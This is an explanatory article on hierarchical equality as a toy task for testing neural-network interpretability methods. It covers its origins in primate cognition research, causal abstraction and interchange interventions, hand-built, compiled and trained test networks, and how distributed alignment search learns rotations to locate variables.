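# Hierarchical equality as a toy test of interpretability methods

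## What is the hierarchical equality task, and why are interpretability methods tested on it?

Hierarchical equality is a small reasoning task about two pairs of objects. The right answer is True when the pairs stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal) and False otherwise. For pairs (w, x) and (y, z), the answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). Psychologists first used the task to study abstract thought in animals and children. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, have since adopted it as a toy testbed, meaning a small synthetic task and network on which they try out a method because they think a right answer is available.

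### The task

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives three examples. The input (A, A, B, B) is True because both pairs are equal, (A, B, C, D) is True because both pairs are unequal, and (A, B, C, C) is False because only the second pair is equal. Matches across the pairs don't matter, so (A, B, A, B) is also True, because both of its pairs are unequal. If a data set has equal numbers of the four kinds of input (same/same, different/different, same/different and different/same), guessing from the first pair alone is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

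A neural network takes numbers as input, so each object must be a vector (a list of numbers). Geiger and colleagues draw these numbers at random. Object A might be (0.3, −0.7, 0.1, 0.9), and object B another list of four numbers. The network receives the four objects' vectors joined end to end, which makes sixteen numbers in this example. Two objects count as equal only if their vectors are identical. The experimenters test the network on newly drawn vectors that did not appear in training, so a network that had only memorised its training objects would fail.

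### Origins in the study of animals and children

In *The codes of man and beasts* (1983), the psychologist David Premack argued that judging relations between relations requires a more abstract mental code than picturing objects in space does. He thought language training could not give a chimpanzee this code, but could help an animal that already had it to use it.

The essay *Sameness Versus Difference* explains why the task is difficult. A subject can tell that two oranges are alike by mentally laying one over the other. That method doesn't work for a pair of oranges and a pair of keys, although both are pairs of like things. The essay therefore rejects the common test in which an animal responds one way to AA and another way to CD, and asks for pairs of pairs instead. In the three labelled examples above, the animal should give one response to AA with BB and to CD with EF, and a different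 response to CD with EE.

Children match relations from about age four or five. Chimpanzees never do so on their own, according to the same essay, but those that have learned plastic "words" for *same* and *different* succeed on their first problem. They label each pair and then match the labels. The essay also allows for "yet another approach", and an animal's correct answers do not show how it reached them.

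Researchers also disagree about how much of this depends on language. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had no language training but had worked with tokens in earlier experiments. They matched relations as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with both language training and practice in analogies. Thompson and colleagues attributed this success to experience with arbitrary tokens that consistently stood for abstract relations. Christie and Gentner (2014) took the same result as support for the view that symbols play a role, because chimpanzees pass in as few as 32 trials, but only after symbolic training, while rhesus macaques fail even with practice on simpler same/different tasks. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson later gave the matching task to 29 baboons, and the Association for Psychological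 Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* presents their findings as proof that animals can see analogies without language. These results count against the language hypothesis, but the chimpanzee evidence is still consistent with a role for symbols of some kind.

### From animals to neural networks

Researchers had a similar dispute about neural networks, which takes some background to follow. A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers in them are called activations. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

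One hidden layer is enough to compute plain equality. For two objects a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), four hidden units can compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, each followed by ReLU. The activations sum to |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero exactly when the objects are equal. For (1, 3) and (1, 2), the activations are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the sum is 1 and the objects differ.

This example comes from *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020), which brought hierarchical equality to neural networks of this kind. Around the turn of the century, Gary Marcus and colleagues had argued that standard networks could not extend equality to objects not seen in training, and would need built-in symbolic operators to do it. Geiger and colleagues agreed that the earlier networks failed, but attributed the failure to how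 experimenters had encoded the objects. In a "one-hot" code, every object has its own input unit, which is 1 for that object and 0 for all others. A new object's unit stays at zero throughout training, so the weights attached to it never change. The network's response to that object then depends on untrained weights and is unpredictable. Random vectors remove the problem because every object uses every input unit.

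They then trained networks on random vectors and tested them on new objects that shared only vector length with the training objects. On plain equality, a network with one hidden layer beat chance almost immediately but needed more than 1,000 examples to get close to perfect. Hierarchical equality was much harder, and a network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. The researchers guessed that such a shallow network had trouble computing the two pair relations and then comparing them. When they added a second hidden layer, the network reached top performance after somewhat more than 20,000 examples. This improvement fits their guess but doesn't establish it, because a second layer makes many other computations easier too.

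Near-perfect performance is the best that can be expected. Geiger and colleagues prove that if a network with continuous outputs classifies two identical vectors as equal, it must also classify some pair of almost identical vectors as equal, unless a tie between the outputs counts as "equal". Such almost identical pairs are rare among random vectors.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network only on plain equality and then used its hidden layer three times in a tree: once on the first pair, once on the second, and once on the two resulting sets of hidden activations. The assembled network scored above chance on hierarchical equality without any training on it, which the researchers called "zero-shot" success. It was close to perfect within 2,000 hierarchical training examples.

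Zero-shot success is a weaker result than it sounds, because it means only that accuracy was above chance. With little or no hierarchical training, accuracy was high on inputs whose answer is False and low on those whose answer is True. A likely reason is that two unequal pairs can produce quite different activations, which a network trained to detect identical vectors will classify as different. The researchers also acknowledge that they put the hierarchy in by hand. They didn't give a tree to the ordinary network with two hidden layers, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it learned one.

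### Causal models and interventions

To ask that question precisely, researchers describe both the network and the suspected algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. Geiger's lecture slides, *Tree-Structured Algorithms as Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a forest fire, where the variable "fire" is True when the climate is dry and there is a campfire. In a neural network, the variables are the activations and the rules are the weighted sums. A short computer program is also a causal model.

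An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and recomputes everything downstream. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example using the obvious program for hierarchical equality, which computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. When the input is four pentagons, both pairs are equal and the output is True. If we change the second pair to a triangle and a square and force the first pair's variable to False, the output is still True, because both variables are now False. The first pair is still two pentagons, so no input could produce this combination without the intervention.

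An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while forcing part of its internal state to take the value it has when the same model runs on a source input. For example, suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), which is False, and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), whose first pair is unequal. Copying the source's value for the first pair into the base run makes both pairs count as unequal, so the program's output flips to True. Anyone can work this out in advance for the program, but for a network an experimenter has to record activations on the source, paste them into the base run and observe the output.

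An alignment is a hypothesis about which part of the network corresponds to which variable of the program, and it determines which activations to paste. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the program predicts.

A small example shows how IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. In their paper on alignments, Geiger and colleagues build a network for logical AND. It takes p and q, each 0 or 1, and mixes them into two hidden units, roughly h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q. It answers True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we align h₁ with p and h₂ with q, then run the network on the base input p = 0, q = 1 with h₁ copied from the source input p = 1, q = 1. The program now has p = 1 and q = 1 and predicts True, but the network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94,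 which add up to 1.54, so it answers False. The program and network disagree on only this one of the sixteen combinations of base and source for h₁, so the IIA for that variable is 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

A different alignment repairs the mismatch. The network's weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees. Rotate the hidden units back by the same angle, and each new coordinate stands for exactly one input and the IIA is 100 per cent. A score of this kind therefore describes a network, a program and an alignment together, and a low one may only mean that the experimenter looked in the wrong coordinates. (Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which the same paper introduced, learns a rotation of this sort by gradient descent.)

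Causal abstraction is the ideal case, in which interventions on the network and on the program always have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues construct an example by setting the weights of a hierarchical equality network by hand, so that four units in the first hidden layer represent the comparison of the first pair and four others represent that of the second. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for an intervention on one comparison, and 531,441 for interventions that replace both comparisons from two separate sources. They supply code that confirms the effects match in every case.

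### Three algorithms with the same behaviour

A high-level algorithm is a short program with named intermediate variables, proposed as a description of what a network computes. In the 2023 alignment experiments Geiger and colleagues compare three of them:

- The both-equalities algorithm computes w = x and y = z separately and then compares the two results. It is the procedure of the chimpanzees that match labels, and Geiger and colleagues say that cognitive scientists widely assume it.
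- The left-equality algorithm stores only whether w = x. Its last step takes that result together with y and z and does the remaining work at once.
- The first-object algorithm stores only the identity of w, and leaves all the comparing to the last step.

The intermediate values are quite different, as the four kinds of input show.

| Input | Both equalities | Left equality only | First object | Output of all three |
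|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, B) | True, True | True | A | True |
| (A, B, C, D) | False, False | False | A | True |
| (A, B, C, C) | False, True | False | A | False |
| (A, A, B, C) | True, False | True | A | False |

The three algorithms would agree in the last column for any input, not just in these four rows. If L is the stored value of w = x, R that of y = z, and F the stored first object, then the last steps of the three algorithms are L = R, L = (y = z) and (F = x) = (y = z). Substituting for L, R and F turns each into (w = x) = (y = z). No amount of testing on inputs and outputs can therefore show which algorithm a network resembles.

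Interventions can distinguish some hypotheses about what a network stores. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (C, C, D, D). Copying the left equality from source to base leaves the output True, because the left pair is equal in both inputs. Copying the first object replaces A with C, which makes the first pair unequal while the second remains equal, so the output becomes False. An experimenter can paste the source activations into the part of the network thought to hold the stored value and see which of these outputs the network produces.

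The first two algorithms, by contrast, are compatible. The left-equality algorithm is the both-equalities algorithm without the variable for the second pair, so a network that matched the both-equalities algorithm perfectly would also match the left-equality algorithm. Saying that a network implements the both-equalities algorithm is the stronger claim, because it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the second comparison. This is why so much of the work on the task concentrates on that algorithm.

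### The case for a toy testbed

Suppose an interpretability method yields a simple algorithm for part of a large language model. Geiger and colleagues note in the alignment paper that a positive result like this could support guarantees about how the model will behave, while a negative one could raise doubts about whether it is safe. The method therefore needs to be checked, but on a large model there is usually nothing to check it against, because researchers use such methods when they don't know what the model computes. Having every weight and activation doesn't settle the question. Geiger and colleagues say that even for a small network trained on hierarchical equality, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it implements the obvious algorithm. They warn against "just-so" stories, accounts that sound right but have no connection with the model's internal workings.

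A small task eases several of these difficulties. Researchers can generate as many labelled examples as they need, because new objects are new random vectors. Training and analysis take minutes, so researchers can easily repeat an experiment with wider layers, different random starting weights or a rival algorithm. The trained networks in the alignment paper answer every training and test example correctly, so mistakes on the task don't confound the results of interventions. There is also a clear candidate for what a method should find.

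Geiger and colleagues give two reasons in *Causal Abstraction* for choosing hierarchical equality. The first is that an obvious tree-structured algorithm solves the task. It checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. The second is that equality reasoning is ubiquitous and has long served as a case study for how living things represent relations.

Only the first of these reasons explains why the task is useful for testing methods. The second makes the answer interesting to psychologists, but that would be just as true of a task on which nobody could check a method. Even the first reason has a limit, because knowing an algorithm that solves the task doesn't tell us which algorithm a particular trained network uses. If a method fails to find the both-equalities algorithm, the method may be weak, or the network may have solved the problem in some other way.

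## Is the algorithm inside the network really known?

Knowing an algorithm for hierarchical equality is different from knowing which algorithm a particular network uses, though the two are easy to confuse. Testing an interpretability method requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what the network computes, so that researchers can check the method's result against it.

How much researchers know about the algorithm inside a network depends on where its weights came from. They can choose the weights by hand, have a compiler produce them from a program, train the network with a penalty for departing from a given internal structure, or train it on the task alone. Most studies of hierarchical equality use the last method. Roughly, the networks become more realistic in that order, but we know less about how they work.

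### Choosing the weights by hand

The best case is the hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction*. Geiger and colleagues know which units hold which comparison because they put them there.

The objects are pairs of numbers, but the construction is easier to follow with single numbers. Let a = |w − x| be the distance between the first two objects and b = |y − z| the distance between the last two. In the first hidden layer, two units compute ReLU(w − x) and ReLU(x − w), which add up to a. Two more units do the same for b. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which add up to |a − b|. It also passes on a and b. The output layer can then compare |a − b| with a + b.

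That comparison nearly solves the task. If both pairs are unequal, |a − b| is smaller than a + b. If exactly one pair is equal, one distance is zero, so |a − b| and a + b are the same. If both pairs are equal, both quantities are zero. The last two cases both produce a tie but need different answers. So we multiply a + b by 0.99, which makes it smaller than |a − b| when one pair is equal, and then add 0.001, which makes it larger than |a − b| when both pairs are equal. The network answers True when 0.99(a + b) + 0.001 exceeds |a − b|.

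| Input (w, x, y, z) | a | b | 0.99(a + b) + 0.001 | \|a − b\| | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.397 | 0.4 | False | False |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.595 | 0.2 | True | True |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | True | True |
| (0.301, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.398 | 0.399 | False | True |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.45) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0505 | 0.05 | True | False |

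Now suppose the base is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and the source is (0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). Each has exactly one equal pair, so the network outputs False for both. On the source, the two left-hand units hold 0.5 and 0. Copying these into the base run, where they held 0 and 0, and leaving the right-hand units at 0.4 and 0 gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The network then outputs True, because 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.892 is greater than 0.1. The both-equalities algorithm also predicts True, because it now compares a False from the source with a False from the base.

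The experimenter has to copy both units. If the source had begun with 0.2 and 0.7, its left-hand units would hold 0 and 0.5. Copying only the first would change nothing, so the network would still output False where the algorithm predicts True.

Geiger and colleagues describe getting from the network to the algorithm as three simplifications. First, we ignore the units that match no variable, in this case the units in the second hidden layer. We then merge the two left-hand units into one variable and the two right-hand units into another. Finally, we merge values, so that (0, 0) counts as True and anything else as False. This last step discards how far apart two unequal objects are, although the network's answer depends on that distance.

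### Why even the hand-built network is not exact

The network gets the last two rows of the table wrong. In the fourth row, the left pair differs by 0.001, and the network treats it as equal. If m is the smaller of the two distances and M is the larger, the network's rule simplifies to answering True when 1.99m + 0.001 exceeds 0.01M. With M = 0.4, m has to be above about 0.0015 before the network treats the closer pair as unequal. The fifth row shows the opposite mistake. One pair is equal, so m = 0 and the answer should be False, but the network answers True whenever M is below 0.1. If objects are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens on 19 per cent of the inputs with exactly one equal pair.

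Better constants make both mistakes rarer but can't remove them. The proof by Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues about continuous networks and plain equality allowed one exception, for networks that count a tie between the outputs as "equal". Hierarchical equality has no such exception. If ties count as False, a network that correctly answers True to (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5) still answers True after a small enough change in z, although only one pair is still equal. If ties count as True, a network that correctly answers False to (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) still answers False after a small enough change in w, although both pairs are now unequal.

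Geiger gets a perfect score from a network like this in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that accompanies the paper, by using 0.999999 where the example above has 0.99, and a constant of 0.00000000000001 where it has 0.001. His network classifies all 100,000 test inputs correctly and agrees with the algorithm on all 2,048 interchange interventions he tries.

Part of the explanation is that the notebook rounds every number in an object to two decimal places, so two different objects are at least 0.01 apart. With these constants, the network fails only when a distance is below about 0.000002. Ignoring rounding errors in the computer's own arithmetic, the notebook cannot generate an input on which this network fails.

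Without the rounding such inputs would exist, but a test would still be unlikely to find one. If we put Geiger's constants into the one-dimensional network and draw objects uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the network errs about seven times in ten million when both pairs are unequal. A test of 100,000 inputs, a quarter of them with both pairs unequal, would return a perfect score roughly 98 times out of 100. A perfect score on random samples is therefore good evidence that failures are rare among inputs drawn the same way, but no evidence that there are none. Geiger and colleagues' exhaustive check is stronger, but it covers only three shapes.

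So on a fixed list of well-separated objects, we know this network's algorithm exactly. On all possible inputs, we know that it very nearly follows the both-equalities algorithm, and we can work out where it departs from that algorithm. That is about as much ground truth as anyone could hope for. But the network is unlike anything a researcher would need help to understand, because each comparison sits in its own units, where even a method that looks at only one group of units at a time could find it.

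### Compiling a program into weights

Building networks by hand is slow. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens (words or other symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and small feed-forward networks between these layers process each position separately.

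Tracr turns programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror these two kinds of layer, into weights. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the sequence x, a, c, x, it first marks the x's as 1, 0, 0, 1 and then averages over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr lists the values each variable could take and translates each operation into a block of weights from a library that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand. It then arranges the blocks in layers and gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. For this program the stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables.

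The resulting network follows the program by construction, but it is very different from a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of its weights and activations are zero. It also lacks superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A method could do well on such networks by exploiting these properties, and then fail on trained networks.

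Lindner and colleagues tried to fix this by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to learn a projection into fewer dimensions, penalizing wrong outputs and departures from the original network's output at each layer. This reduced the fraction program from 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss of performance. When they compressed it to eight, the projection dropped the inputs the task doesn't need and mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables that matter.

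For a sorting program, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled network gave every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. This happened even though they trained only the projection and penalised changes to the layer outputs. They concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer exact ground truth. They also recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method.

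Tracr would also change the hierarchical equality task itself. The compiler needs a finite vocabulary because it has to list every value a variable can take, so a compiled version of the task would have a fixed set of objects. This would remove the almost-equal pairs, but it would also rule out testing the network on newly drawn vectors.

### Training a network to have a given structure

The alternative is to add to ordinary training something that pushes the network towards a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the test for causal abstraction as a training signal.

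For hierarchical equality, we would decide in advance that four particular units will represent whether w = x. At each training step, we would draw a base and a source, paste the source's activations for those four units into the base run, and compare the network's output with the both-equalities algorithm's output under the same intervention. Training would then adjust the weights to reduce the difference, taking both runs into account because the same network produced the pasted activations when it processed the source.

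Geiger and colleagues illustrate the effect with another network for logical AND that gets every input right but fails some interventions. Its first hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, its second computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers True when their sum exceeds 1. When p = 1 and q = 0, the first unit holds 0.45. Pasting that value into a run on p = 0, q = 1, where the second unit holds 0.5, gives a sum of 0.95, so the network answers False where the algorithm predicts True. Six of the 32 possible interventions fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. A single training step raises the 0.45 weight to about 0.50 and the 0.5 weight to about 0.55, with small changes elsewhere. This raises the IIA to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers when there is no intervention.

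Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training error is exactly zero over all pairs of base and source, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, but real training runs don't reach zero error. They also applied the method to larger networks for reading digits in a grid, following commands in a simulated world and judging how two sentences relate. It gave higher IIA than the alternatives they tried, but they note that perfect IIA is rare in complex networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method on data from people with type 1 diabetes, warns that the results can also depend on which part of the network the researcher assigns to which variable.

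Gupta and colleagues found a more serious gap when they wanted networks for testing other methods. Interchange intervention training intervenes only on the parts of the network that are aligned with a variable, so it doesn't constrain what the other parts do. For example, suppose an algorithm computes 3x + 2, and a network computes its output by adding up three units. One unit, which we align with the algorithm, holds 3x + 2. The other two hold x and −x, which cancel. On x = 1 the output is 5. If we copy the aligned unit from a run on x = 4, the output is 14, as the algorithm predicts, and every other test of the aligned unit will succeed too. But if we copy the second unit from the run on x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 although no variable of the algorithm has changed, which shows that the network has machinery the algorithm leaves out.

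Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty. Their strict version of the method also pastes activations into parts that match no variable, and penalises the network if its answer changes. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out data. For comparison they trained models without the extra penalty. These had perfect IIA as well, but parts that should have been irrelevant often altered the output. (Perfect IIA can mislead in worse ways when the experimenter is free to search for the alignment, a problem for later sections.)

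The InterpBench collection holds 86 small transformers. Eighty-five have the structure of Tracr programs, and the other has a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had proposed for how a language model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". These networks look much more natural than compiled ones. In one plotted layer of the network for the fraction program, the spread of weights is close to that of a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC, an automated method for finding which components matter, on all three kinds of network and disabled the components it rejected. The accuracies of the InterpBench models then tracked those of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracies of the compiled models did.

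But we don't know these networks as well as the compiled ones. The extra penalty makes the leftover parts irrelevant for inputs like those in training, but they may matter for others. It also lets them contribute a constant. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, instead of pasting in activations from another input, some components outside the intended mechanism affected the output. They acknowledge that their circuits (the sets of components meant to carry out the algorithm) may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

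They also noticed that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change inside the network, and several interpretability methods rely on it. They claim that InterpBench gives a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. I don't think this follows for methods that use gradients, since they might fail on InterpBench because of how its models were trained.

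InterpBench also assigns variables to whole attention heads and layers. Gupta and colleagues note that evaluating DAS, which looks for variables in rotated combinations of units, would require networks trained at a finer grain.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) apply such training to the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task as RASP programs, four that sort the list and check the result and two that look for duplicates by counting. They then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to make 100 networks for each algorithm, with different sizes and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

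They scored pairs of networks by how hard it was to tell them apart from their hidden activations, where 1 means indistinguishable. Networks built for the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All of this assumes that training preserved each algorithm. But with a similar set of networks for hierarchical equality, some built to follow the both-equalities algorithm and others the first-object algorithm, researchers could directly test whether a method identifies the right algorithm.

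### What freely trained networks learn

Most hierarchical equality studies offer no such check. In the same notebook, Geiger also trains an ordinary network with three hidden layers on about a million examples. He describes its performance as perfect, although the training log shows 99.6 per cent accuracy, or about 4,000 errors on the training set. He then asks whether the network implements the both-equalities algorithm. Nobody can tell from how it was trained, because training rewarded only right answers.

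This changes what an experiment on the network can establish. If a method finds, with a high IIA, that the network follows the both-equalities algorithm, the result may well be correct. But it doesn't show that the method can recover a known answer, because the evidence for that answer comes from the method itself. Sun and Toneva make the general point that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements it.

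Modular addition gives good reason to doubt that a network is bound to find the both-equalities algorithm just because it is so natural. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. An obvious geometric solution is to place the numbers around a circle, turn each into an angle, and add the angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found small transformers that did this, and the procedure became known as the Clock algorithm.

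Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other was the same except that its attention was constant, so it mixed the two inputs in fixed proportions. Both learned to place the numbers on circles. The standard network then followed the Clock algorithm, but the one with constant attention followed a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

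The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Unlike adding angles, this fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. The network compensates by using several circles that order the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent.

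Two measurements distinguished the networks. If a network only uses the average of its two inputs, nudging either input should have the same effect on the output. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the standard one. Under the Pizza algorithm, the network's score for the right answer should also fall as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. When one circle was isolated, a formula that includes this effect explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores of the network with constant attention, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

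If someone had used that network as a testbed before 2023, with the Clock algorithm as the supposed right answer, a method that correctly failed to find the Clock would have looked broken. A formula that explains three quarters of the variation might have looked like a partial success. The same could happen with hierarchical equality, where the both-equalities algorithm is the supposed right answer. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side, and others that did something more complicated than the Clock or the Pizza.

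In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute how deep the difference goes. They trained networks of one to four layers and found that in all of them, the activity of individual units rises and falls in regular waves as the input numbers change. Each unit is active for a set of candidate answers, and units with different wavelengths are active for different sets. The right answer is the one the sets have in common.

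They compare this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 might leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, much as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

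The measurements still sort the networks into two groups, but this changes what the networks in each group have in common. McCracken and colleagues recount a sharper dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations. One account held that these networks represent permutations as linear operations and compose them. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting permutations into classes. So researchers who analyze a small network by hand can also get its algorithm wrong, which makes their answer weaker ground truth than an algorithm that someone built in.

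In hierarchical equality too, networks that do different arithmetic can implement the same algorithm. The hand-built network compares distances. We could build another that first turns each distance into something close to 0 or 1, for instance by computing ReLU(1000a) − ReLU(1000a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 and 1 once a reaches 0.001, and then compares the two results. The two networks fail on different inputs. But on well-separated objects, interchange interventions on the left-hand units give the same answers in both, and both count as implementing the both-equalities algorithm. A researcher who wants to predict which almost-equal pairs the network will get wrong therefore needs to know more than which algorithm it implements.

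## How does distributed alignment search look for the equality relations, and what did it find?

In the hand-built network, each comparison has its own units, so an experimenter can test it by copying those units' values from one run to another. Training doesn't require this separation, so a trained network may spread each comparison over a whole layer, with every unit carrying some information about both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding the comparisons in that case. It comes from the 2023 alignment paper, which Geiger and colleagues published in the proceedings of a conference on causal learning and reasoning in 2024.

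### Why copying units can fail

The problem already appeared in two dimensions in the small network for logical AND, whose hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q. Copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to True, but it doesn't. The table compares that swap with one in rotated coordinates.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
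| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with h₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with a rotated coordinate copied from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

When p is 1, it adds 0.94 to the first unit and 0.34 to the second. Copying only the first unit leaves the 0.34 behind, which is the difference between −0.26 and 0.08.

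The last row uses the rotated coordinates y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂. If we substitute the formulas for h₁ and h₂, we find that y₁ equals p and y₂ equals q. The base therefore has (y₁, y₂) = (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). We copy y₁ from the source into the base, which gives (1, 1), and rotate back to get the new values of the two units. Both units change although we replaced only one coordinate, and the network answers True.

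We can find this rotation by hand because the network is linear and its weights amount to a turn of 20 degrees. Finding it for a layer of 16 units is much harder, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 independent angles and the ReLU means we can't just undo the weights. DAS instead learns the rotation by gradient descent.

### The search, step by step

The experimenter starts with a trained network and a high-level algorithm, then chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues call this number the intervention size. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and only a matrix R changes. Each training step goes as follows:

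1. Draw a base input and one or two source inputs.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variables set to their source values. Its answer is the counterfactual label, the answer the network ought to give if the alignment is right.
3. Run the network on the same inputs and record the activations in the chosen layer.
4. Multiply the activations by R, replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variables with the sources' coordinates, and multiply by the inverse of R to get back to ordinary units.
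5. Let the network finish the base run from there, and measure how far its answer is from the counterfactual label.
6. Adjust R slightly to reduce that error.

For example, suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), the source is (D, E, F, F), and we replace the left relation. The first pair is equal in the base and unequal in the source. After the replacement, the algorithm treats both pairs as unequal, so the label is True. The correct answer for both original inputs is False, so the network can't produce this label by repeating its answer to either one. It has to combine the left relation from the source with the right relation from the base.

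As a formula, the layer's new activations are

h* = R⁻¹( P₀R h(b) + P₁R h(s₁) + P₂R h(s₂) )

Here b is the base, s₁ and s₂ are the sources, and h( ) is the list of activations that an input produces in the chosen layer. R rewrites that list in rotated coordinates. P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the first variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₂ does the same for the second variable. P₀ keeps the coordinates we are not replacing. The three pieces occupy different coordinates, so adding them leaves each one unchanged, and R⁻¹ converts the sum back into activations the network can use. If we replace only the left relation, the P₂ term drops out and P₀ keeps the right relation's coordinates from the base. In the AND example, P₁ keeps y₁, P₀ keeps y₂, and R is the rotation by −20 degrees.

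DAS looks for the R that minimises the sum, over many draws of base and sources, of

−log p(counterfactual label)

where p is the probability the network assigns to the label when its activations are h*. If the label is True and the network gives True a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If a better rotation raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. IIA itself would be useless for training, because a tiny change to R usually doesn't change any answers, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow.

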